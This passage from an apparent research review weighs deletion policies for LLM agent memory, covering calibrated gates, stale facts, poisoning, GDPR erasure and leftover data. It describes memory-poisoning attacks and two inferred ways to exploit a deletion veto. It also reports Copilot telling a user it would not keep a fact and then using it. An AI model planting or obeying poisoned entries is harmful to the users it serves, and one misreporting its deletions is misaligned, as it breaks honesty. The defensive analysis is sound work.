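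Other uses of conformal risk control have the same problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a worst case in which a single threshold works perfectly for the majority but breaks the error limit for a minority, and no mechanism detects this. In *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026) measured the effect using a model that marks objects such as cars and pedestrians in street scenes. They grouped the images by how much road was visible and allowed the model to miss 10% on average. With a more cautious threshold, the model marks a larger area, so it misses less but gives less precise information.

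| Method | Average loss | Loss in worst group | Marked area relative to true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 9.6% | 18.7% | 2.9 times |
| One threshold per group | 8.9% | 10.2% | 50.8 times |
| One threshold, rare groups weighted more | 4.3% | 10.1% | 6.8 times |

Setting a threshold for each group protected the rare groups, but some had so few examples that the marked areas became uselessly large. Weighting the rare groups more heavily was a compromise that made the threshold stricter for every group, and the guarantee still covered only a weighted average of the groups.

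STAM could use the same options. If the calibration set has the same mix of labels as the full set, it contains about 668 protected types. Calibrating on these alone would give a true 1% bound for protected types, but it would lower the permitted total loss from 10.2 to about 5.7, so the gate would clear even less than it does now.

This calibration set would contain only about 81 items of never-forget types, too few to support a separate 1% bound for them. Even with no losses, the formula gives 1/82, or about 1.2%, so no cut-off could meet that bound.

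Giving never-forget types more weight doesn't make up for having too few labelled examples of them. If they counted for half of the average, each one's loss would be multiplied by about 7. The extra 1 in the formula would also become about 7, because that would be the worst possible loss for the next type. The permitted total loss would then be about 4.3, so deleting all the memories of a single never-forget type would exceed it. Developers would need many more labelled examples of the most important memories to get a useful guarantee for them.

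### Simpler ways to choose deletions

Haghifam and colleagues also tested a simple rule that does not use the classifier. It deletes an archived memory if STAM has not marked its status as ongoing or historical, unless the memory is a diagnosis. The table compares this rule with the two gates. The last column is calculated from their published percentages.

| Rule | Store removed | Safe memories cleared | Correct deletions | Never-forget memories lost | Deletions per never-forget memory lost |
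|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | 2.3% | 16.1% | 92.9% | 0.3% | about 280 |
| Looser gate | 14.7% | 76.3% | 69.4% | 8.1% | about 70 |
| Status only | 26.4% | 83.4% | 42.3% | 42.8% | about 24 |

The status rule deleted 264 of the 617 never-forget memories. Its precision was hardly better than that of random deletion, which would be about 39%, the share of all archived memories that were safe to forget. Whether a fact is still current is evidently a poor predictor of whether anyone will need it again.

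Another option is to apply the gate only to memories that the agent itself proposes to delete. STAM's update model can propose deleting a memory that no longer seems useful. In their closest test to the original veto, Haghifam and colleagues ran 535 such proposals from 12 patients through the strict gate. The gate blocked 509 and allowed 26 deletions, which removed 0.05% of the store. Of these, 22 were correct.

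The 22 correct deletions made up 10.2% of the safe proposals, so about 216 of the 535 proposals must have been safe. That is 40%, almost the same as the share of safe memories in the archive. The update model, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, therefore chose deletions about as well as a random draw from the archive would have. A larger model might do better, but Haghifam and colleagues tested their local system with only this one.

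A gate is clearly necessary with such a proposer, but the strict gate also blocked about 194 of the 216 safe proposals (90%). As a veto, it would prevent most wrong deletions but also cause the stagnation that Sun and colleagues warned about.

### Is it worth clearing so little?

Haghifam and colleagues give two reasons to delete memories from the history store: it takes up space, and it becomes harder to search as it grows. Both reasons are weak at this scale. STAM's memories average about 35 tokens, so the 562 deletions saved roughly 20,000 tokens, about as much as two of the benchmark's conversations. Even a perfect gate could have removed only about 13% of the store, because the rest was either still active or protected.

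The possible harm is much larger. Suppose that keeping an entry counts as 1 unit of harm, as in the earlier cost rule, and that the agent will eventually need every never-forget memory. The strict gate saved 562 units and lost two such memories. Even if the uncertain memories it lost had no value, it was worth running only if losing a never-forget memory does less than about 280 units of harm. A forgotten drug allergy could easily do more. The break-even point is about 70 units for the looser gate and 24 for the status rule.

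Haghifam and colleagues are cautious about deletion mainly because an outdated memory may still be useful. Their other experiments support this, though not on every benchmark. When they hid the history store from GPT-5, its score fell by 5.0 points on *MedMemoryBench* and by 31.7 points on a set of questions about hospital records, but rose by 1.6 and 0.5 points on two other benchmarks. History mattered most for questions about the past. In the hospital set, 15 questions asked for a patient's lowest recorded value, and GPT-5 answered 60% of them correctly with the history but incorrectly without it.

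GPT-5 also seemed able to use a large memory store. On *MedMemoryBench*, its accuracy was 52.9% with STAM's usual selection of memories and 63.8% with all of them. For a store of this size, keeping the history looks like the better choice.

The case for the gate could be stronger for a store that grows over decades. A memory gets the same result at every review unless someone retrains the classifier or changes the cut-off, so the risk of wrongly deleting it doesn't build up as it can when a language model makes a new judgment each time. But memories that were safe to delete and that the gate failed to clear would also stay in the store.

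To clear more memories under the same bound, the gate would need a classifier that better separates safe memories from protected ones. Bedi and colleagues found that scoring models differed widely when their thresholds were set with the same 15% target for missed false statements. On summaries of doctor–patient conversations, GPT-5-mini met the target by flagging 13.7% of sentences, while a small local model had to flag all of them. Haghifam and colleagues suggest that more context about a memory's long-term relevance might help their classifier. For example, the text of a single walking-distance result doesn't show whether it was a routine measurement or the baseline for a later treatment, but the rest of the patient's record might.

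## Wrong deletion compared with wrong retention of outdated facts

The clinical gate kept almost everything, which makes sense only if wrong deletions do much more harm than wrong retentions. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) compared the two errors by corrupting the labels a system used to identify outdated facts. The experiments contain no confidence score, so they do not test an uncertainty veto, but they help show how cautious such a veto should be.

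### Filtering out facts judged stale

Vinayaka divides the use of memory into three stages:

1. A resolver judges whether each fact is current, superseded, expired, historical or in conflict with another.
2. An assembly step decides which facts to put in the text that the model will see, and how to present them.
3. A generator, which is a language model, answers the question from that text.

In Vinayaka's illustration, a user says "I live in Boston" in January and "I moved to Austin" in February. A model that sees both statements gives Boston as the user's home, and a model that sees only the second gives Austin.

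The experiments vary the labels and the assembly step but keep the candidate facts the same. "Dropping" here means leaving out facts judged superseded or expired. The facts stay in the store, so dropping only approximates deletion. The experiments measure the harm of lacking a fact for one answer, whereas a real deletion would cause that harm every time the agent needed the fact.

The benchmark has 530 questions about synthetic facts, each with about ten candidate facts, most of them distractors. Some facts never change, while others expire, get replaced, or change and then change back. Using perfect labels to drop stale facts raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 58.3% to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding the same headings and bullet points without dropping any facts had no clear effect on the two models where Vinayaka tried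 it, so the improvement came from removing facts.

### How label errors reverse the gain

Vinayaka then took 204 of the questions and replaced each label with a random wrong one, with a probability of up to 50%. The table shows the change in accuracy from dropping facts, compared with showing all of them without labels:

| Model | Gain, perfect labels | Gain, worst labels | Share of correct labels at which the gain is zero |
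|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.186 | −0.181 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.186 | −0.176 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.230 | −0.176 | 69% |

A second run on GPT-4o-mini, with different random errors, also tested a gentler policy that keeps every fact but labels it and sorts the facts by label:

| Labels correct | Needed current facts dropped | Gain from dropping | Gain from keeping all, with labels |
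|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +0.181 | +0.157 |
| 89% | 5.4% | +0.108 | +0.093 |
| 83% | 9.3% | +0.074 | +0.054 |
| 74% | 16.7% | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| 61% | 25.5% | −0.098 | −0.118 |
| 55% | 27.9% | −0.123 | −0.118 |

Keeping everything with labels failed because the model could see every current fact but was misled by labels that wrongly marked some of them as out of date. At most levels, this policy did slightly worse than dropping the facts. A veto that blocks a deletion but marks the entry "probably obsolete" could fail in the same way, because the assistant would see "never email the client without approval" and disregard it.

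By interpolation, dropping facts and keeping them give equal accuracy when dropping removes about 18% of the needed facts. This break-even point is far higher than the 2% cut-off calculated earlier for the email rule, mainly because the benchmark counts all wrong answers equally. In the table, accuracy falls by roughly one point for each additional percentage point of needed facts dropped. If an error caused by a missing fact were ten times as bad as one caused by a stale fact, the break-even point would fall to about 2%.

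Random label errors may also do less harm than real ones. Vinayaka tested a rule-based resolver that labelled 81% of facts correctly, and dropping the facts it labelled outdated gave GPT-4o-mini no gain. With random errors at a similar accuracy (83%), the gain was 0.074, although on a smaller set of questions. The resolver ignored exact repetitions, so it failed when a fact changed and then changed back. If the consultant set the email rule, lifted it in March and restored it in April in the same words, the resolver would ignore the April message as a repeat of the original and still treat the rule as lifted.

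### The two errors side by side

To compare the errors directly, Vinayaka corrupted labels in one direction at a time, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 questions. These are the gains over showing all the facts without labels:

| Labels corrupted | Errors keep stale facts | Errors drop current facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.180 | +0.047 | 0.133 |
| 40% | +0.107 | −0.033 | 0.140 |

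Both differences are statistically significant, but the loss of 0.033 on its own is not. At 40% corruption, dropping current facts therefore clearly eliminated the benefit of filtering, but it may not have made filtering worse than no filtering.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the choice of baseline. If errors kept every stale fact, the model would get roughly the same text as in the baseline, so the gain couldn't fall much below zero, but dropping current facts could push it well below zero. The same asymmetry exists in real memory stores, because a model given both an old and a new address can still pick the right one, but it can't recover a missing address.

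The benefit of dropping facts also depended heavily on whether an outdated version existed. For facts that had never changed, GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly when it saw everything, so dropping facts could not help, and with the worst labels it lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points. For facts that had changed and changed back, dropping raised accuracy by 41 points with perfect labels and by 18 points even with the worst ones. There were only 34 questions of each type, but the difference is large. Unless the consultant has revised the email rule, there is no older version to confuse the assistant, so deleting the rule has little benefit.

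### Choosing a policy from known outcomes

Dropping stale facts helps when the labels are good and hurts when they are bad, so Vinayaka tested a way to choose between dropping them and keeping everything. Vinayaka split the 204 questions into a calibration half and a test half, and treated each of the six corruption levels as a separate deployment. If dropping beat keeping everything on the calibration half, the system dropped stale facts on the test half. Otherwise, it kept everything.

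This policy had an accuracy of 0.655, compared with 0.641 for always dropping, 0.569 for never dropping and 0.662 for the best choice in hindsight. It beat always dropping by nine answers out of 612, which came from the same 102 questions at six corruption levels. Most of the advantage came from the highest level, where dropping was right only 46% of the time. Developers who know their labels are good would gain little from the procedure, but it could protect others from a bad default.

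Vinayaka points out that this is not a label-free confidence gate, because it needs questions with known answers from each deployment. It also makes one decision for the whole deployment, whereas an uncertainty veto has to decide about each entry separately.

An attempt to confirm the main result on MemoryAgentBench, a published benchmark, was inconclusive. Its FactConsolidation task gives a model a numbered list of facts in which later statements override earlier ones. Vinayaka first developed the prompts on a short version of the task. Dropping superseded facts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 36% to 80% on questions that needed one fact, but lowered it from 9% to 4% on questions that needed several. The system had often grouped unrelated facts and then dropped all but the newest. After Vinayaka changed the grouping step, dropping superseded facts also raised accuracy on questions that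 needed several facts, from 14% to 28%.

Vinayaka kept the prompts fixed and ran 100 new questions with a longer list of facts. Accuracy was 20% when all facts were kept and 23% when superseded facts were dropped, a difference of 3 points (95% interval −1 to +8). The facts needed for the answer reached the resolver in only 26 of the 100 cases, so the test could provide little evidence about wrong deletion or wrong retention.

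### How much an outdated fact hurts when the new one is present

Keeping an outdated fact can be very harmful even if the agent also retrieves its replacement. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Two memory systems returned the same current statement as their top result for every question. One had overwritten the older versions, while the other had kept them and filled the rest of its results with them.

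Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ran a similar test on FactConsolidation. They gave models four statements, including the current fact, and replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of that fact. They told the models in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer.

| Test and model | Accuracy without the outdated version | Accuracy with it |
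|---|---|---|
| Murshed, Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | 98.3% | 32.7% |
| Murshed, GLM-4.6, no dates | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| Murshed, Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Murshed, GLM-4.6, years shown | 97.2% | 95.7% |
| Poikarayil and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Poikarayil and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Showing the year almost eliminated the damage in Murshed's test. In a store with reliable dates, wrong retention may therefore do little harm, at least for facts that replace one another. The statement numbers in the other test helped less, perhaps because its current facts are made up, while the outdated ones often match what a model learned in training. For example, the test lists Thomas Kyd as the "current" author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and Beaumarchais as the "outdated" one. Some of the errors may come from that prior knowledge rather than the age of the fact.

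Results on the same benchmark vary widely between systems. *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy on single-fact questions when its memory system revokes superseded facts and 63.0% when it does not. But in *StateFuse* (2026), keeping all versions and keeping only the latest both gave 97.5% accuracy on 282 questions with conflicting facts. Refusing to answer whenever the facts conflicted lowered accuracy to 64.9%, so a system that stops at every conflict would lose many correct answers.

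Dates help only if they are correct. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a stale note alongside the correct value from an authoritative source. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain stale note, but followed it in 94% to 100% of cases under the two strongest manipulations, which made the note look newer. A clean-up step could have the same effect in practice if it rewrites an old note and stamps it with today's date. Removing the stale note brought accuracy to at least 95% at all four model sizes.

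A system can hide a fact from the model without deleting it. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, kept all past observations in an archive but hid superseded facts from the model when a question was about the present. Leaving those facts visible lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 points on three sets of questions. That is a large harm from wrong retention, but it comes from showing the facts to the model, not from storing them.

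Murshed also tested ERASE, a method in which a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five stored facts closest to a new statement. Later answers were correct 98.0% of the time with GLM-4.6 and 86.7% of the time with the weaker Qwen2.5-14B. With Qwen2.5-14B, the search returned no version, old or new, of 13.3% of facts. The model had deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement did not mention.

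Even this careless deletion did much better than keeping everything without dates, which scored 57.3% on the same 150 facts. Keeping everything with dates scored 95.9% on the full set of 468. The better policy therefore depended on whether the model had the date each fact was recorded.

### Outdated facts that nothing openly contradicts

In the tests above, a newer statement directly replaces an older one, but real changes are often less obvious. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a new remark invalidates an old memory without mentioning it. In half, the memory and the remark concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change has indirect consequences; for example, a user who cycles to work mentions having broken a leg.

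Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old memory still holds. The second takes the old memory for granted, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third makes an ordinary request, such as for a commute plan, whose answer should reflect the change. The table shows accuracy for the best of the models tested and for CUPMem, a prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini:

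| System and type of change | Asked directly | False premise | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem, same attribute | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, indirect | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% and CUPMem 68.0%. Of five existing memory systems, only one scored above 10%. Later systems do much better. *TRACE* (2026) reports about 90% on two of three groups of scenarios with indirect changes, using a Gemini model. A system may still record a change but fail to act on it. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), a system checked each draft answer against facts that had changed, including ones the draft relied on without stating. This raised the overall score from 68.6% to 73.6%.

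Chao and colleagues also examined the errors of LightMem, the best of the five existing systems. When the new remark arrived, LightMem retrieved the old memory among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. The rest stayed in the store even though no gate had blocked their removal. A developer with such a system would therefore first need to improve how it detects outdated entries.

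Unlike a veto, CUPMem marks a matter as unresolved and stops the model from relying on the old value when new evidence casts doubt on an old memory but does not establish a replacement. This suits the cycling commute, because the assistant can ask how the user is getting to work. It would be dangerous for the email rule, because the assistant could email the client as if there were no rule. If it doubts whether the rule still applies, it should ask for approval.

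### Errors that agents copy from their own memory

Even without an attacker, an agent can store entries that were never correct by saving a failed attempt as an example to follow. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents based mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to query health records, one planned driving routes and one classified network attacks.

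The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps if the stored output was right, but otherwise the agent repeats the error and may store it again. The health-records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed set of 100 examples. When it saved everything it did, it accumulated 2,411 examples and answered 13.0% correctly. When it saved only attempts that passed a strict check against the right answer, it answered 38.9% correctly.

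Xiong and colleagues then added deletion. The agent removed an example once it had retrieved it more than a set number of times and the resulting work had scored poorly on average. The strict judge used the right answers, while the other judge was a language model without them:

| Accuracy before → after deletion | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 38.9% → 42.7% | 50.9% → 51.8% | 63.3% → 67.7% |
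| Language-model judge | 31.4% → 32.0% | 37.0% → 34.0% | 60.7% → 53.1% |

As in Vinayaka's experiments, the same deletion policy helped or hurt depending on the quality of the judgments behind it. Requiring a minimum number of retrievals is a simple safeguard because it prevents deletion until there is some evidence about an example. It would also protect the email rule as long as the assistant hadn't retrieved it.

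With the strict judge controlling what was saved, deleting rarely retrieved examples cut the number of stored examples by 60% to 83% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The earlier argument against clean-up based on use was about stored constraints, which may have no substitute. An agent that loses one worked example can usually learn the same thing from a similar one.

A faulty entry can also do lasting damage before anyone removes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent that follows a faulty rule leaves records of having followed it, and may later derive the same rule from those records, in which case deleting the original rule would not be enough. Their evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. They also found that, in seven of nine comparisons, agents that stored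 only records of past tasks outperformed agents that stored derived rules.

This weakens the earlier argument that later reviews can correct wrong retentions. The argument holds for an old address that is unused in the store, but a faulty rule that the agent uses every day may have spread by the time the veto on deleting it is lifted.

Giving an agent full control of its memory does not reliably solve the problem. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents inspect, revise and delete their notes while working through 400 puzzle tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. The notes lost detail as the agents rewrote them, so a check that covers only deletions would miss much of this damage.

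### When wrong deletion costs more

Wrong deletion does more harm than wrong retention when an entry has no substitute and no outdated entry conflicts with it, because the model loses information it needs and gains almost no clarity. Most stored constraints fit this description. There is also more reason to keep entries when their dates are reliable, since a capable model can then tell old versions from new ones, and when the judge is weak, like the language model that lowered the network agent's accuracy by 7.6 points.

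Wrong retention can do as much harm as wrong deletion, or more, when memory holds several undated versions of a fact or when an agent keeps copying a faulty example. In these cases, a strict veto on deletion would preserve the most harmful entries. But the benchmarks probably understate the harm of wrong deletion, because they score an outdated team name and a broken prohibition as equally bad.

Under the cost rule, each entry already needs its own threshold, and whether a reliable replacement exists helps indicate where to set it. If the store contains both a client's old address and a confirmed new one, the system can remove the old one while still somewhat unsure. None of these studies tested a veto with thresholds set this way.

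## Poisoned and withdrawn memories that a veto would keep

An uncertainty veto treats keeping an entry as the safe choice. This is a mistake for entries that an attacker planted or that a person wants erased, even if the agent might find them useful later.

### How attackers plant memories

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store false or harmful content that influences its later work. The attacker doesn't need access to the memory store. An agent may read a web page or an email for one task, save part of it as a note, and retrieve the note weeks later for another task. By then the original page or email is no longer in the agent's context. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check that looks at one exchange at a time cannot cover both the exchange where the content was stored and the one where it is used.

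Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, followed planted entries through 310 cases in each of 24 set-ups, which combined two agent programs, four memory systems and three models. In one case, a planted rule told a home assistant to share lock and camera details with an after-sales group without asking again. The table shows how far the planted content got on average:

| Stage | Share of all cases |
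|---|---|
| The agent stored it | 84.2% |
| The agent recalled it in a later task | 76.1% |
| It influenced the agent's decisions | 53.7% |
| It caused the intended harm | 50.3% |

These rates apply only once the content has reached the agent, so they do not measure the chance that an attack succeeds in the wild. Published rates also depend on what researchers count. Lin, Hao and colleagues list one 2026 attack that worked in 76.6% of cases where the agent retrieved the planted entry, but in 35.6% overall.

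Chen, Xie and colleagues also tested clean-up, using a neutral prompt that did not identify the planted entry. The agents removed or neutralized the entry in 86.3% of poisoned cases. They did so while keeping every memory they needed in only 56.1%, so more than a third of the successful removals also lost a needed memory. The results depended heavily on the agent program. With the same model (GPT-5.5) and the same memory system, repair fully succeeded in 93% of cases in one program and 24% in the other. A veto might have saved some of the needed memories, but it might also have kept some of the planted entries.

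Deleting memories based on how often or how recently the agent accessed them is unsafe for stored constraints and is also a poor defense against poisoning. Lin, Hao and colleagues warn that it can preserve planted entries, which an attacker wants the agent to retrieve often, and discard legitimate ones.

### How an attacker could exploit the veto

Two attacks on an uncertainty veto follow from how it works. Both are inferences, not results from tests of a veto.

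An attacker could make a planted entry look ambiguous. Suppose the assistant has stored a note that the partner approved all emails to the client's new accounts contact. The note came from an outside document, but nothing in its wording shows that. The clean-up step proposes deleting it and estimates a 30% chance that the agent will need it. With a threshold of 20%, the veto blocks the deletion. If the fallback keeps the note, it could stay in use indefinitely.

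The opposite attack makes a valid constraint look obsolete. Suppose the assistant reads a document that falsely says the consultant's work for the client is finished. The email rule has already gone unused for four months, and the document seems to confirm that it is no longer needed. The clean-up step becomes less uncertain about the rule, so the veto doesn't block its deletion. The closest evidence comes from Hu and Ramachandran's tests with small models, in which a model followed a stale note almost every time when the note was made to look newer.

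No single threshold can stop both attacks. Lowering the threshold makes the email rule harder to delete but also protects more planted notes. A score that is well calibrated on ordinary entries may not help either, because the attacker supplies some of the evidence the score depends on.

The first attack works because a single score can mix two kinds of doubt. Doubt about whether the agent will need an entry is a reason to keep it, but doubt about whether the entry is genuine is a reason to stop using it. The earlier cost rule can separate them. It favored deletion if p × L < c, where p is the chance of needing the entry, L the loss if it is missing, and c the ordinary cost of keeping it. Let q be the chance that the entry is planted, and H the harm it would do if it is. Deletion is then the cheaper choice if

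```
p × L < c + q × H
```

For the accounts-contact note, let p be 0.30 and c be 1. L might be only 10, because losing a genuine approval means asking the partner again. The expected cost of deleting the note is then 3, so the system would keep it under the original rule. But if there is a 10% chance that the note is planted, and a planted note would do 50 units of harm, the expected cost of keeping it is 1 + 5 = 6. The system should then remove the note from use, even though it is probably genuine.

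Estimating q requires a record of where each entry came from, because an entry's wording can mislead. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe tests where agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. They also discuss work on how summarizing outside content, or repeating it through a trusted tool, can give it authority it never had. A system should therefore record an entry's origin when it stores the entry and keep that record through every rewrite. But the origin is only a clue to q. In another study they cite, stronger penalties for untrusted sources could recover accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

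### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have personal data about them erased "without undue delay". The duty falls on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. At least one of six grounds must apply:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or used them.
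- The person withdraws the consent that the processing relied on, and there is no other legal ground for it.
- The person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds. An objection to direct marketing needs no such weighing.
- The processing was unlawful.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- The controller collected the data when offering an online service directly to a child.

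The article also lets a controller refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or official task, public health, or legal claims. The controller may also refuse if erasure would prevent or seriously impair research, statistics or archiving in the public interest.

A model's doubt about future usefulness is not one of these exceptions. Usefulness can matter under the first ground, because a controller may show that it still needs the data for a specific purpose. But the controller must already have that purpose, and showing the need doesn't defeat a request that rests on another ground. Suppose the client's consent is the only legal ground the consultant's firm has for storing the client's home address. If the client withdraws consent, the firm has to erase the address even if the assistant estimates a 35% chance of needing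 it. The firm may refuse to erase an invoice that tax law requires it to keep, even if the assistant will never need it.

Many withdrawals have nothing to do with data protection law. If the consultant set the email rule and now withdraws it, the withdrawal is a new instruction from someone entitled to give it. Blocking the deletion would let the model's estimate override the consultant's decision about their own rule.

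### What remains after a deletion

Even when nothing blocks an erasure request, the information often survives. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and told the user it would not retain the fact, then used it in a later reply because the chat history still contained it.

Ohrimenko then tested an agent with memory on invented personal facts. Its prompt told it to remove information on request. After such requests, it still answered 96% of questions about the withdrawn facts with one small OpenAI model and 98.5% with another. Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, reduced both figures to 2.5% and still answered every question about the other facts. It works in three steps:

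1. For each reply, DeLLM gives the model only a few relevant past messages and records which ones it used.
2. When a user asks to delete something, it finds the messages that match the request.
3. It follows the records forward and deletes every reply that used those messages, every reply that used those replies, and so on.

The third step is necessary because a reply can reveal a fact without repeating it. If the user says "I live in Paris" and later asks for a running route, the suggested route may still reveal the city after the original message is deleted.

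In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such leftovers by giving an agent a made-up secret, building a summary that repeated it, and deleting the original record. A single direct question to Qwen2.5-7B then recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar types of secret. Matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it. The summary contained the original text word for word, so the test shows what happens if a copy survives but doesn't measure how often real summaries contain one.

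A secret can leak even when memory holds no full copy of it. When Saleh and colleagues stored a secret's three parts separately, along with the rule for combining them, three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. They also found that a careless audit can miss a leak. In one test, the scoring program looked for the answer in the wrong field and gave two models an official score of zero, although their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases.

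*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written summaries. The researchers hid random codes in 50 chat histories and had the system store key facts from each session. After they deleted only the raw records, the summaries still leaked the code in about a fifth of cases. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for this audit as 0.20 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 on GPT-4o-mini. A later table puts Gemma at 0.21, the same rate as without any deletion, so deleting the raw records had no measurable effect.

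Summaries may leak real facts more often than random strings, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that summarizing tends to drop random strings but keep facts that a model can paraphrase, such as a medical condition. Deleting or redacting the affected summaries brought the leakage to zero. The evidence on rewriting them is inconsistent, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues report zero leakage while Xu and colleagues report 0.11 and 0.10 for the same audit, possibly from a different version.

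Information can also survive in commercial products after a user has deleted everything. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, told five assistants the details of two invented people in June and July 2026, then deleted all memories and chats. The assistants still disclosed the details in this share of replies:

| Assistant | Disclosure after full deletion |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% |
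| Replika | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 3.7% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

The ranking is uncertain because it is based on only two invented people. On direct questions, Copilot's rate was 23.8% after ordinary conversations but 1.9% after conversations that contained cues to remember the details.

Developers can inspect open systems to see where deleted information remains. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested Mem0, which deleted 20 memories on request but still had six secrets in its history file. Such a file is a useful backup during clean-up, but it leaves the deletion incomplete when a user has requested erasure.

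### Deleting too much

Deleting everything that might be related to a request quickly destroys useful memories. Ohrimenko tried deleting every message whose wording was similar enough to the request. To remove withdrawn facts as thoroughly as DeLLM did, this method had to delete so much that accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

Narrower searches leave too much behind. *MemCut* (2026) reports that deleting the entries matched by a search left 48% to 86% of facts recoverable from what remained. Letting a language model choose which of those entries to delete still left 39% to 76% recoverable.

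Tracing where entries came from works better, but it can also delete too much. *Forget the Lineage*, by Lin, Hao and colleagues, reports results for LinEra, a system that erases everything derived from a deleted message. When a model had summarized whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each memory drew on only four turns of conversation, the same request erased 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

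Suppose the client asks the firm to erase a home address, and the same session summary holds the only copy of a stored constraint, the email rule. Erasing the summary would also erase the rule, although nobody asked for that. Saleh and colleagues' method avoids this by rebuilding each affected summary from its remaining sources. In their tests, it reduced recovery of the secret to zero, but they had a complete record of which messages each summary used.

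Real records may have gaps. In *MemLeak* (2026), a study of memory that includes images, following recorded links reduced leakage after deletion from 48.7% to 12.0%. When a model also checked the remaining images for related content, leakage fell to 2.0%, but the model flagged 21% of those images for removal.

An uncertainty veto could help here if it applied only to the side effects of an erasure. The system would always delete the address. If that would also remove something that looks like a rule, the veto would pause that removal, and the system would either rebuild the rule without the address or ask the consultant to state it again.

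### A different rule for each source of a deletion

The threshold and the fallback should therefore depend on who requested the deletion and where the entry came from. The table covers four common cases:

| Source of the deletion | What the system should verify | Effect of doubt about future need | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's request | The user's identity, their authority over the entry, and any legal duty to keep it | None | Ask which entries the user means, then delete them and their copies |
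| A security quarantine | Signs that someone planted the entry | None | Take the entry out of use at once and hold it for review |
| The agent's own clean-up | How likely the agent is to need the entry, and how costly its absence would be | Blocks the deletion | Keep the entry in force and ask its author |
| An instruction in outside content | Nothing, because it does not count as a request | None, because even a confident score cannot authorize the deletion | Keep the entry and report the instruction to the user |

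The original veto suits only the agent's own clean-up. Even there, the threshold should depend on where the entry came from. A rule the consultant typed needs stronger protection than a note copied from a web page. TypeCompact already does something similar during compaction by weighting items by source.

Outside content can still be evidence. An email saying that the client has moved is a reason to check the address. But if an email says to delete the email rule, the assistant should treat that as information about what the email contains, not as an order.

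Knowing which user made a request may not be enough to decide whether to remove a memory. Xu and colleagues distinguish the person who requests a removal, the person who authorizes it and the operator who carries it out, though one person can fill several of these roles. If the partner imposed the email rule on everyone in the firm, the consultant can ask to have it removed, but only the partner can authorize that.

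Attackers could also try to exploit quarantine by making the email rule look planted. As a simple precaution, the assistant should stop relying on a suspicious permission while it is under review, but keep obeying a suspicious prohibition. In both cases it would ask before emailing the client. This won't always be safe, because an attacker could also plant a harmful prohibition, such as one against reporting payment errors to the bank, so the review has to happen soon.

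An erased entry must also stay erased when memory is restored from a backup. Lin, Hao and colleagues require the restored version to respect every deletion and withdrawal of access made since that backup.

### If someone fakes the authority to delete

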